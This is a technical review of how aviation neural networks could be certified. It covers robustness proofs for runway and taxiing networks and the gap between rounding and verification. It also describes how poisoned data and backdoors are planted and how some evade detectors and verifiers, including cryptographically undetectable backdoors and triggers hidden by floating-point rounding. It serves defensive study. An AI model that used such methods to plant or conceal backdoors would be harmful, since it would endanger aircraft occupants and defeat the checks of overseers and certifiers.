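A uniform brightening of 10 grey levels is 13 times the certified radius, and nearly any visible patch also exceeds it. Even this guarantee requires the network to recognise the runway 99% of the time through noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, which would hide most details of a distant runway.

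The system also cannot know p exactly. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the network must give the same answer on about 690 noisy copies of a picture. At 30 pictures a second, it must run more than 20,000 times each second. If each certificate has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, up to about 108 of the 108,000 issued each hour could be false. An applicant could demand higher confidence, but this would take more copies and more computation.

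A controller usually needs a number instead of a class, and *Detection as Regression* (2020) adapts the method by taking the median of the noisy outputs. If the attacker changes the image by a distance of no more than σ, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy outputs for the original image. If those percentiles put the aircraft 3 metres left and 4 metres right of the centreline, the attack cannot move the estimate outside that range. This guarantee is more useful for control because it is in metres, but the limit on the attacker is still a distance in pixel values.

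### Proofs about lighting and runway boxes

One way to make the region more realistic is to describe a physical change with a few numbers. If a single value sets how much brighter the whole image becomes, a verifier has to cover one dimension instead of thousands.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, applied this to a runway detector at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The network draws a box around the runway, and the requirement concerns the overlap between that box and the true one:

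IoU = (area shared by both boxes) / (area covered by either box)

The overlap must stay at 0.5 or more for every allowed change. A verifier first calculates how far each edge of the box could move, and Cohen and colleagues then calculate the smallest overlap exactly. They can do this because moving an edge away from its true position always lowers the overlap, so the worst case has every edge at one end of its range. Applying interval arithmetic to each step of the formula would give a looser bound.

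The experiment used only 40 synthetic pictures of one airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. It allowed brightness to change by up to 0.02, which is much less than light changes on a real approach, and independent noise in each pixel of up to only 0.002. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, these limits are about five grey levels and half a grey level.

An overlap of 0.5 is also a weak requirement for landing. The smallest runway in the pictures covered 70 pixels, such as a box 10 pixels wide and 7 high. If the network drew a box of the correct size 3 pixels too far to one side, the overlap would be 49/91, or 0.54, and the detector would pass. With a 60-degree field of view at 2 kilometres, those 3 pixels correspond to about 27 metres, more than half the width of a typical large runway.

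Other researchers verify the runway's corners or similar points instead of a box, because these points are used to estimate the aircraft's position. *LARD 2.0* (2026), the successor to the original runway collection, cites robustness guarantees for such a network. Checking each point separately can be misleading, because four errors in the same direction affect the position estimate differently from four that distort the runway's shape. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) therefore verifies the points against a joint requirement.

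For camera rotation, Theau and Ducoffe suggest combining proof with search. In ten rounds, their program narrowed the range of angles that might contain the worst case to less than a fifth of the original. A slower exact verifier could then examine only the remaining angles. This would save much computing time, but the other angles are safe to discard only if the error varies as smoothly as the method assumes.

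These proofs suit natural disturbances well, because clouds and banking vary along a few dimensions. An attacker has no reason to stay within those dimensions and could, for example, paint a line, which a proof for every brightness level does not cover.

### Models of the camera

A more ambitious approach links the camera image to the aircraft's position, so that an engineer can state the requirement in terms of the flight. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) identifies the lack of this link as a central obstacle to verifying a vision-based landing. It uses the geometry of a perspective camera to calculate the image from each position, writes this calculation as a neural network with weights set by hand, and attaches it to the controller. A verifier can then analyse the combined network from position to command. The geometry is exact, but the scene is idealised and omits shadows, rubber marks and objects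 that someone has placed beside the runway, unless the engineer adds them.

In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) trained an image generator. The taxiing benchmark in the verification competition, in which four numbers determine the whole image, comes from this work. They attached the generator to the controller and proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

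A generator learns from real or simulated pictures, so it can include variation that no one could write as a formula. But it also adds another learned component to the safety case. Katz and colleagues proposed a measure of how much of the real variety the generator reproduces. This measure is a statistical estimate, so it has the usual difficulty with rare cases. Training the generator on known attacks would extend the proof to similar attacks, but an adaptive attacker would choose a different kind.

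### A contract between perception and control

The last reply is to specify the network's output instead of the picture. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft should always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. This requirement concerns the aircraft, so it doesn't depend on a definition of a taxiway picture. It must still be determined how accurate the network's estimates need to be to meet it.

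In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyse the controller and aircraft without the camera network, and automatically derive the weakest condition on the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. Any network that meets this condition is acceptable, however it works internally. The condition applies to sequences of outputs, so it can allow an isolated error while ruling out several in a row.

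The earlier vehicle whose position error halves every second shows how such a contract works. If the camera's estimate is never wrong by more than ν, an error of r becomes at most r/2 + ν/2 at the next step. The engineer can therefore prove, without examining any images, that a vehicle that starts within 1.5 metres of the centreline stays there as long as ν is at most 1.5 metres.

This is the best available way to decide what to require, because it expresses robustness as a permitted error in metres rather than a pixel distance. It also separates strange outputs that the controller can tolerate, which are harmless, from errors that would break the contract, such as the alternating ones that pushed the simulated aircraft off the taxiway.

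The contract does not show that the network's estimate will always be within 1.5 metres of the true position. Proving that for every picture an attacker could arrange again requires a way to describe those pictures. Pasareanu and colleagues suggest checking the condition during operation, but that again requires an independent source for the true position. For now, an applicant could prove the control side of such a contract but would have to support the camera side with independent sensors, tests against strong attacks, and limits on who can place or paint anything near the runway.

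## Whether poisoned data and hidden backdoors can be ruled out

Controlling who can paint marks near a runway does not help if someone tampered with the network before it reached the aircraft. A supplier of training images can slip in false examples, and a company that trains networks for others can build in behaviour its customer never asked for. Some researchers hope that an authority could detect such tampering by testing the finished network, scanning its weights or proving properties of it. Others argue that no inspection can replace knowing where the network came from.

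### How poisoned data changes a network

A simple collision warning system might learn only one number from data, the distance below which it should alert. It separately averages the distances in encounters labelled "alert" and those labelled "clear", then sets the boundary halfway between the two averages. With 1,000 alert encounters averaging 2 km and 900 clear ones averaging 6 km, the boundary is 4 km. If an attacker adds 100 false "clear" encounters at zero distance, the clear average falls to 5.4 km and the boundary to 3.7 km, so the system no longer alerts for an intruder at 3.8 km.

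That attack needs 5% of the data, and an honest test set with enough encounters between 3.7 and 4 km would expose it. A backdoor is much harder to notice. Suppose the system computes a score

s = w·x + v·t

where x is the ordinary input and t is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In ordinary tests t is always 0, so the results reveal nothing about v. A few poisoned examples that contain the trigger can teach the system a large v without affecting its accuracy on the test set. An image network has no separate input for a trigger, but it can learn to detect one from the pixels.

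*BadNets* (2017) was the first work to plant backdoors in image classifiers. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), its networks did well on test data but mislabelled objects such as stop signs when a simple visual mark was present. The backdoor could also survive retraining for a new task. Later attackers made the poisoned data harder to spot. Some used only images that looked normal and had plausible labels. Others added no mark and mislabelled a few pictures that shared an ordinary feature, such as a red car.

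Attacks can succeed by poisoning a very small share of the data. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned in one application and 0.005% in others. In a set of a million runway images, those shares would be 10,000 and 50 images, but the results come from other tasks and may not carry over.

### Ways into the training process

Purchased data is the most obvious route for an attack, because a manufacturer can hardly photograph every runway in every season itself. Pre-trained networks are another, because an attacker can download a public network, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name. A manufacturer that adapts such a network to find runways might inherit the backdoor even if its own images are clean. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and networks it relies on.

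Controllers that learn by reinforcement produce their own training data by acting in a simulator, so anyone who can alter the simulator, or the computer it runs on, can alter the data. When the evaluators in Reese's programme built backdoored controllers for their tests, they often needed to change only the rewards.

### Backdoors in control policies

TrojDRL, one of the first attacks of this kind, planted backdoors in networks that played Atari video games. The trigger was a small grey square in the corner of the screen. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) introduced a stronger attack. It assumes an attacker who has broken into the training computer and can change recorded observations and rewards after each simulated run, but does not control the controller's actions. The attack altered less than 0.05% of the observations in six simulated environments, including robot navigation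 and driving. The backdoors worked more reliably than those of earlier attacks, and the controllers still performed well when no trigger was present.

Rathbun and colleagues also prove why good performance is no reassurance. In the training problem as the attacker has changed it, a controller is optimal only if it meets two conditions:

- it always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present;
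- it is optimal for the original task in every ordinary state.

A better training algorithm therefore produces both a better controller and a more reliable backdoor. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the long-term value of every state. In the practical attack, the attacker has to estimate those values.

An attacker would need access to the sensor data to put a grey square on the screen, but some triggers are ordinary events in the world. The evaluators in Reese's programme trained a simulated car with a laser scanner to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle. When other moving objects took particular positions around the car, such as flanking or tailing it, it headed for the obstacle instead. In collision avoidance, the trigger could be a formation of nearby aircraft. Each measured position would be correct, so a check for falsified data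 would find nothing wrong.

### A vote among separately trained networks

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that does not require finding the poisoned examples. It divides the training set into k parts and trains a separate network on each, and all k networks vote at run time. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example changes one part and therefore at most one vote.

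If the winning answer c has n_c votes and the runner-up has n_r, the answer cannot change as long as the number of inserted or deleted examples is at most

ρ = ⌊(n_c − n_r − b) / 2⌋

where b is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose 250 networks vote 140 to 110. In the less favourable case, ρ is ⌊29/2⌋ = 14. Fourteen poisoned images can turn at most 14 votes, which leaves the result at 126 to 124, whatever the images contain. Altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the guarantee covers only seven altered images.

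*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger works only when the training data is poisoned. For example, if networks trained on clean data would ignore a certain sign beside the runway, 14 poisoned images cannot make the sign change the outcome of a 140 to 110 vote.

Fourteen images are 0.0014% of a training set of a million. Even a unanimous vote of 250 networks would tolerate only 124 poisoned images. To tolerate 10,000, or 1% of the training set, an applicant would need at least 20,001 networks, each trained on about 50 images.

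The method's main weakness is that networks trained on small parts of the data are less accurate. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that the system provably tolerates for at least half of the test images.

| Task | Training images | Networks | Ordinary accuracy | Tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
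| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

For traffic signs and photographs, using more networks reduced both accuracy and the typical guarantee, because the weaker networks agreed less often.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because all the networks can then learn general features from the full set of unlabelled images, and each needs only its own share of the labels. With 250 networks, Levine and Feizi reached 90.33% accuracy on the photographs and, for at least half of the photographs, tolerated 124 false training labels. This method could suit a manufacturer that takes its own pictures and pays a contractor to label them.

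There may be little room for improvement against general poisoning. If a useful network needs at least n examples, N examples can train at most N/n networks on separate data, and a vote among them tolerates at most about N/(2n) poisoned examples. If a runway detector needed 10,000 images, a million images would support 100 networks and tolerate about 50 poisoned images. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partitioning with the most data-efficient training method comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, though this depends on the unproved conjecture in the title. Finite Aggregation, a refinement from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), gets stronger guarantees by using each example in several networks.

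An applicant would also have to keep the parts separate. If all 250 networks started from the same downloaded network, a backdoor in that network could affect every vote. The aircraft would have to run all 250 networks on every image, or 7,500 evaluations a second for a camera that takes 30 images a second.

### Certificates for control policies

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the voting method to controllers that learn from recorded runs instead of by acting in a simulator. It splits the recordings into parts, trains a controller on each, and has the controllers vote on every action. If 50 controllers vote 40 to 10, the margin of 30 again means that adding or removing up to 14 recordings cannot change the chosen action. Replacing one recording with another counts as two changes.

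Guarantees about individual actions may still leave a critical moment poorly protected. In a video game, most wrong moves do little harm, but one made as the ball reaches the paddle loses the round. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower bound on the total reward. Their program finds the actions that a given amount of poisoning could cause at each step, follows every resulting path, and reports the lowest total reward.

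They tested voting among 50 controllers on two video games, Freeway and Breakout, and a driving simulation called Highway. Counting votes over several recent moments made the controllers more robust in Freeway, where the best action rarely changes from one moment to the next. In Breakout and Highway, it often did worse than voting on each moment separately.

COPA requires a fixed list of possible actions, which suits the five ACAS Xu advisories but not a continuous rudder command. The reward guarantee also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which excludes random gusts of wind. Wu and colleagues warn that the certificates do not hold if an attacker changes many recordings or modifies the training algorithm. The certificates therefore offer little protection against an attacker who has broken into the training computer, as in *SleeperNets*.

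### How well detectors do

The TrojAI programme tested whether inspection alone can find a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in 2019 and published its final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026. Evaluators trained many clean and backdoored networks, and competing teams wrote programs to tell them apart.

The teams relied on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's stored numbers. It is fast and works best on small networks when clean and backdoored examples are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that pushes many inputs towards the same wrong answer. It requires more computation but was arguably more successful, especially for larger networks.

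The table gives the best trigger-inversion result that Reese and colleagues list for some of the rounds. The score, AUC, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Networks | Round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
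| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Grid-world controllers, artificial trigger | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Grid-world controllers, trigger made of ordinary obstacles | August 2023 | 1.00 |
| Classifiers of internet traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores on controllers are encouraging, since the teams detected even a trigger made of ordinary obstacles. But these controllers were small networks that navigated a simple grid, and the teams had example networks to practise on, which an attacker who designs a backdoor for one aircraft would not supply.

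Detectors also overfitted to the round they were built for. Small changes in how the evaluators trained the networks, such as a different learning rate, could reduce the detectors' accuracy. The detectors also raised false alarms because clean networks sometimes learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors.

An attacker who can try again on every landing may not need a backdoor that works every time, and detectors had mixed results on less reliable backdoors. In one round for question-answering networks, such backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. In the language-model round, four detectors had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

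Even a good backdoor detector, though useful for screening suppliers' networks, could not support a claim anywhere near aviation's stricter limits. Suppose one delivered network in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoors but also flags 10% of clean networks. Among 1,000 networks, it would flag about 100 clean ones and probably the bad one. A network that passed would still have about a one in 9,000 chance of containing a backdoor.

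### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not be enough to rule out backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient detector can find.

They compare an honest training program, which produces a classifier h, with a dishonest one, which produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

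| P(D(h) = 1) − P(D(h̃) = 1) | is negligible

so the test flags backdoored classifiers almost exactly as often as honest ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the black-box version, the test can only submit inputs and see the answers. In the much stronger white-box version, it also sees the weights and the training data.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the classifier's output only when the signature is valid. This works for any classifier, as long as secure signature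 schemes exist.

Testing has practically no chance of finding such a backdoor. If one random string in 2¹²⁸ were a valid signature, a century of testing at a million inputs per second would have about a 10⁻²³ chance of triggering it. Even someone who reads the weights and recognises the signature checker cannot find an input that activates the backdoor. But recognising the checker would be enough to reject the network, and an aviation authority can insist on seeing the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from such an inspection, although they suggest that a skilled attacker might be able to.

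The white-box result covers a simpler kind of network, with one hidden layer of randomly chosen weights that training never changes:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers gᵢ and bᵢ, hiding a pattern in them. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore the answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, under a different assumption.

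### What the theorem does not show

The white-box proof does not cover ordinary flight networks, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box backdoor could survive further training.

The paper also concerns a dishonest trainer rather than a dishonest data supplier. It notes that existing statistical tests would probably detect backdoors planted through poisoned data, which suggests that such backdoors do not meet its definition of undetectable. A manufacturer that trains its own network on purchased images therefore faces a different and possibly easier problem than one that buys a finished network.

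The attacker also has to deliver the trigger. Haze and sensor noise would make it hard to get a signature hidden in exact pixel values through a camera, although error-correcting codes could make the signature less fragile. An attacker who can send false messages over a data link would have an easier task.

The theorem refutes the claim that inspection can always replace trust in the trainer. A little extra training does not solve the problem either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

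### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) ask whether a user could remove any backdoor from a network without knowing whether it contains one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see.

The starting point is a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and runs the program to get x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of those two answers. The u's cancel, so the result is x + y if all three answers are correct, which happens about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. A saboteur who corrupted the program's answer for one particular x and y would gain almost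 nothing, because the user rarely runs the program on that pair.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for machine learning if the correct answers nearly follow certain simple rules, including linear functions, polynomials, and some yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. The proof does not assume that the network is free of tampering, and the methods do not require access to its weights.

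Few flight networks are likely to qualify. The position of a runway, for example, is not a simple polynomial in 40,000 brightness values. Some control laws are nearly linear, but an engineer could write those down without training a network.

Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of the input, is less restrictive but protects against fewer backdoors. The 2022 paper shows that it can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by less than a known amount. According to the 2024 paper, however, an attacker can instead corrupt every input near a chosen target. A network that misplaced the runway in every picture of one airport would give the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies of such a picture.

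TrojAI also tested practical methods for removing backdoors. The best one that Reese and colleagues describe for traffic-sign classifiers uses a second network to correct the first one's internal signals. It left 7% of triggered images misclassified as the attacker intended, with 96% accuracy on ordinary images. A simpler method, which removes suspicious weights, left 24% misclassified and reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 71%. The correcting network learned from 288 example classifiers, half of them backdoored. An applicant would have to certify this network too. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved.

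### Retraining from audited data

A manufacturer that distrusts a supplier's network can discard it and train a new one from random weights. This takes little compute for a controller as small as the ACAS Xu networks and more for a large image network. Retraining eliminates any backdoor that existed only in the supplier's weights, but a backdoor that came from poisoned data would return if the new network were trained on the same data.

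If the supplier has to do the training, it can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box attack changes only those numbers. The customer could supply the numbers, or several independent parties could generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The authority could instead repeat the training and compare the weights. Levine and Feizi made their training exactly repeatable by sorting the examples and fixing the random numbers, so exact repetition is possible at least for modest networks.

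### Proofs that ignore where the network came from

A proof that covers every input in a region also covers any inputs there that contain a backdoor trigger. If a verifier proves that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, then no backdoor can make it do so for those inputs, whoever trained it.

This is consistent with the theorem about undetectable backdoors. An efficient verifier that could always prove a network without a backdoor robust would also expose a backdoored one, so the theorem implies that no such verifier exists for the networks it covers. In practice, a verifier would run out of time on both kinds of network, but current verifiers do finish on the ACAS Xu networks.

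Rounding the inputs, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu, also leaves few combinations that could hide a backdoor's key. Five inputs with 100 values each give 10 billion combinations, and a computer that evaluates a million per second can try them all in under three hours. The results would include every output that a backdoor changed, but the engineer would need a reference, such as the original lookup table, to recognise which outputs are wrong.

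A backdoor that turns the aircraft towards an intruder would still satisfy a rule that forbids only the advisory "clear of conflict". Proofs for networks that process camera images cover only small pixel changes, so they don't cover a visible trigger such as a sign beside the runway.

### What provenance records can establish

For camera networks, much of the case therefore depends on records of where the data and weights came from. EASA's data-management objectives already require traceable data, and Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and checks on a model's origin as part of a layered defence. They did not test how well such records prevent attacks.

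A record can show that a file has not changed since a named supplier delivered it, but not that the supplier was honest. An auditor who checks every image against its label may find nothing wrong if the attacker used normal-looking images. Employees with legitimate access can also poison data before anyone records it.

Records are more useful when combined with voting. An applicant could train one network on each supplier's images instead of dividing the images by content. A dishonest supplier would then control only one vote, however many images it had poisoned. With five suppliers and a vote of four to one, no single supplier could change the result. This would require independent suppliers, each providing enough images to train a good network alone.

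## Whether the network that flies is the one that was verified

Good provenance records can show where a network came from, but the aircraft runs a converted copy of the file that the engineers trained and verified. The copy runs on different hardware, often with less precise arithmetic. Rounding can make it behave differently from the original, and an attacker can change it on purpose.

### From the training computer to the aircraft's memory

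Engineers train networks with high-performance tools that may not suit a safety-critical aircraft computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that moving a network to more limited hardware can introduce subtle discrepancies. The table traces a network through that move.

| Step | What happens | What can change | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Engineers save the network in an exchange format | The file omits details such as the order of additions | EASA objective LM-06 |
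| Quantisation | They round the weights, for example from 32 bits to 8 | Nearly every weight shifts slightly | LM-06 |
| Compilation | A tool turns the network into code for the aircraft's processor | The tool may merge layers or reorder sums | LM-06, then DO-178C |
| Loading | Staff install the file on the aircraft | Someone may install an old or altered file | Configuration control, DO-326A |
| Execution | The processor copies the weights into memory and uses them | Faults or attacks may flip stored bits | DO-178C, DO-254 (hardware), DO-326A |

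EASA's check on each transformation of the network comes from objective LM-06. If the applicant later changes the aircraft's hardware or the development tools, it must work out which objectives to reassess. The draft standard ED-324 asks applicants to ensure that the conversion preserves the network's performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the match between the trained and converted networks can be checked only after integration, not on a single piece of software or hardware, so this check comes late.

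Preserving performance is also a weaker requirement than preserving behaviour. If a conversion corrects 50 errors in a large test set and introduces 50 new ones, accuracy stays the same. But the new errors may lie in a region that a verifier had proved safe for the original network, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, which gives about seven significant decimal digits. The processor rounds after every operation, so a small number can be lost when it is added to a large one. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 0 when working from left to right, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴. Subtracting first gives 1. Slides on network verification from the car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026) list this sum as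 a "precision detector", because 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 in either order.

Each unit in a network adds up many products. A graphics processor splits that work among its cores, so it may add the products in a different order from an ordinary processor. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that common exchange formats such as ONNX do not contain enough detail to settle questions such as the order of addition.

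They also give an example in which rounding breaks a simple property. Some networks replace the sigmoid with x/(|x| + 1), an activation function that takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, this function never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

Rounding errors are tiny, but most proofs ignore them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and CORA among the tools that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. These tools' ACAS Xu results therefore apply to an idealised network rather than the one a processor would run.

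### Proofs that fail on the running network

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that this gap can make a robustness proof false. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a verifier that in principle always finds either a proof or a counterexample, on two small image classifiers. For 32 test images per classifier, they adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove the image robust, then looked for a counterexample in the running network. They tried five ways of computing each network and found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases.

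A fast technique called Winograd convolution failed in 32 of 64 cases, while plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor failed in 8. An applicant who switched to the faster technique after verification could therefore invalidate some proofs without changing any weights.

Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the limit of what the verifier could prove. Murray's results suggest that normally trained networks are much safer in practice. For three such classifiers, Murray took the test images that an exact-arithmetic certifier had certified at the usual radius, searched for counterexamples with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, and found none. Counterexamples did exist for specially constructed inputs, but only at radii of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

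A dishonest supplier can make a network's rounding errors far larger without changing certificates that assume exact arithmetic. Murray altered a digit classifier in this way, and its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were demonstrably false. For a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were demonstrably false.

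*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor hidden by rounding errors. When the top-left pixel of an image is slightly brighter than black, the running network shifts its answer by one digit, but rounding in the verifier's calculations keeps the backdoor switched off. The verifier, MIPVerify, reported that small changes could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the network without the backdoor, when the true figure was 100%.

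Zombori and colleagues also propose a simple defence, changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This did not affect accuracy and should permanently disable the backdoor about half the time. In a test where the backdoor survived, the verifier exposed it on 98.3% of the images. They warn that other numerical attacks may be possible.

Murray reports that Szász and colleagues planted backdoors in networks that are triggered by features of the computing environment, such as the order of addition or the number of bits used. Such a network could pass every test on the training computer and misbehave only on the aircraft's computer. Proofs and tests therefore need to match the hardware and software used in flight.

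### Proofs that allow for rounding

A verifier that accounts for rounding by always rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up may still exclude the processor's result if the two add numbers in different orders. Continental's slides give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 + 1, whose exact value is 2⁵³ + 2. A 64-bit processor that adds from left to right gets 2⁵³, but a verifier that adds the two ones first gets bounds that contain only 2⁵³ + 2. The slides announce a new verifier designed to handle differences in order.

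Murray instead adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let m(x) be the winning answer's lead over a rival at input x, and L a limit on how fast that lead can change as the input changes. In exact arithmetic, the answer is safe from any change of size up to ε if m(x) > Lε. For the running network, Murray requires

m(x) > Lε + E

where E is a bound on how much rounding could affect the comparison for any input within ε. The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly and Murray's method certified. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic to get a tighter value of E.

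| Task | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst case | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Items of clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| Small colour photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Allowing for rounding worsens results only slightly, except on the photographs. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on that task, even though Murray's comparison undercounted its rounding errors. Murray's method takes milliseconds per image and, at the usual radii, certifies nothing on the maliciously altered networks. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not.

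Neither tool certified any images in 16-bit arithmetic. The worst-case rounding error grows with the number of terms in a sum. For 3,072 inputs, the number of terms multiplied by the rounding error of one operation is about 0.02% in 32-bit arithmetic but 150% in 16-bit. A manufacturer that chose 16-bit arithmetic to save memory might therefore be unable to prove anything this way.

Engineers could also try to verify the actual program. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems written in C, ranging from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned correct results for 11% of the problems and incorrect results for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. With roughly one wrong result for every four right ones, they are not yet usable as certification evidence.

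### Verifying a network of whole numbers

Quantisation can solve the rounding problem, because integer sums are exact in any order if they don't overflow. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers has a magnitude of at most 16,384, so a sum of 40,000 products stays below 656 million, well within the 32-bit integer limit of about 2.1 billion. A verifier and an aircraft that follow the same integer rules will therefore get identical results.

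Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation for this reason. They note that verifiers for binarised networks, an extreme form of quantised network, are sound and can in principle settle every case. When they wrote in 2020, however, researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

The proof must cover the quantised network, because quantisation changes the function the network computes. Suppose engineers round weights between −1 and 1 to the nearest multiple of 1/127. Each weight can shift by up to 0.004, so the sum in a unit with 45 inputs of size up to 1 can shift by up to 0.18. This could change an ACAS Xu advisory when two scores are close. The engineers must also specify exactly how the processor rescales and rounds numbers between layers, since those steps introduce errors too.

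### Certificates that a simple program can check

The verifier may also contain programming errors. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature verifier would be nearly infeasible, and that the verifier should instead output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

A proof that a verifier's conclusion is correct can be a short list of numbers. Suppose a verifier has concluded that no input satisfies x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.5 together. Adding the last two conditions gives x + y ≥ 1.5, which contradicts the first. The certificate lists a multiplier for each condition, here 1, 1 and 1, and the checker only has to multiply and add. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing such certificates in fractions, which a checker can process without rounding, so nobody needs to trust the solver that found the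 multipliers.

The checker needs to be more reliable than the verifier. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect both the checker and the verifier. Researchers have since developed a checker that is formally proven correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes it as the first such checker for neural networks.

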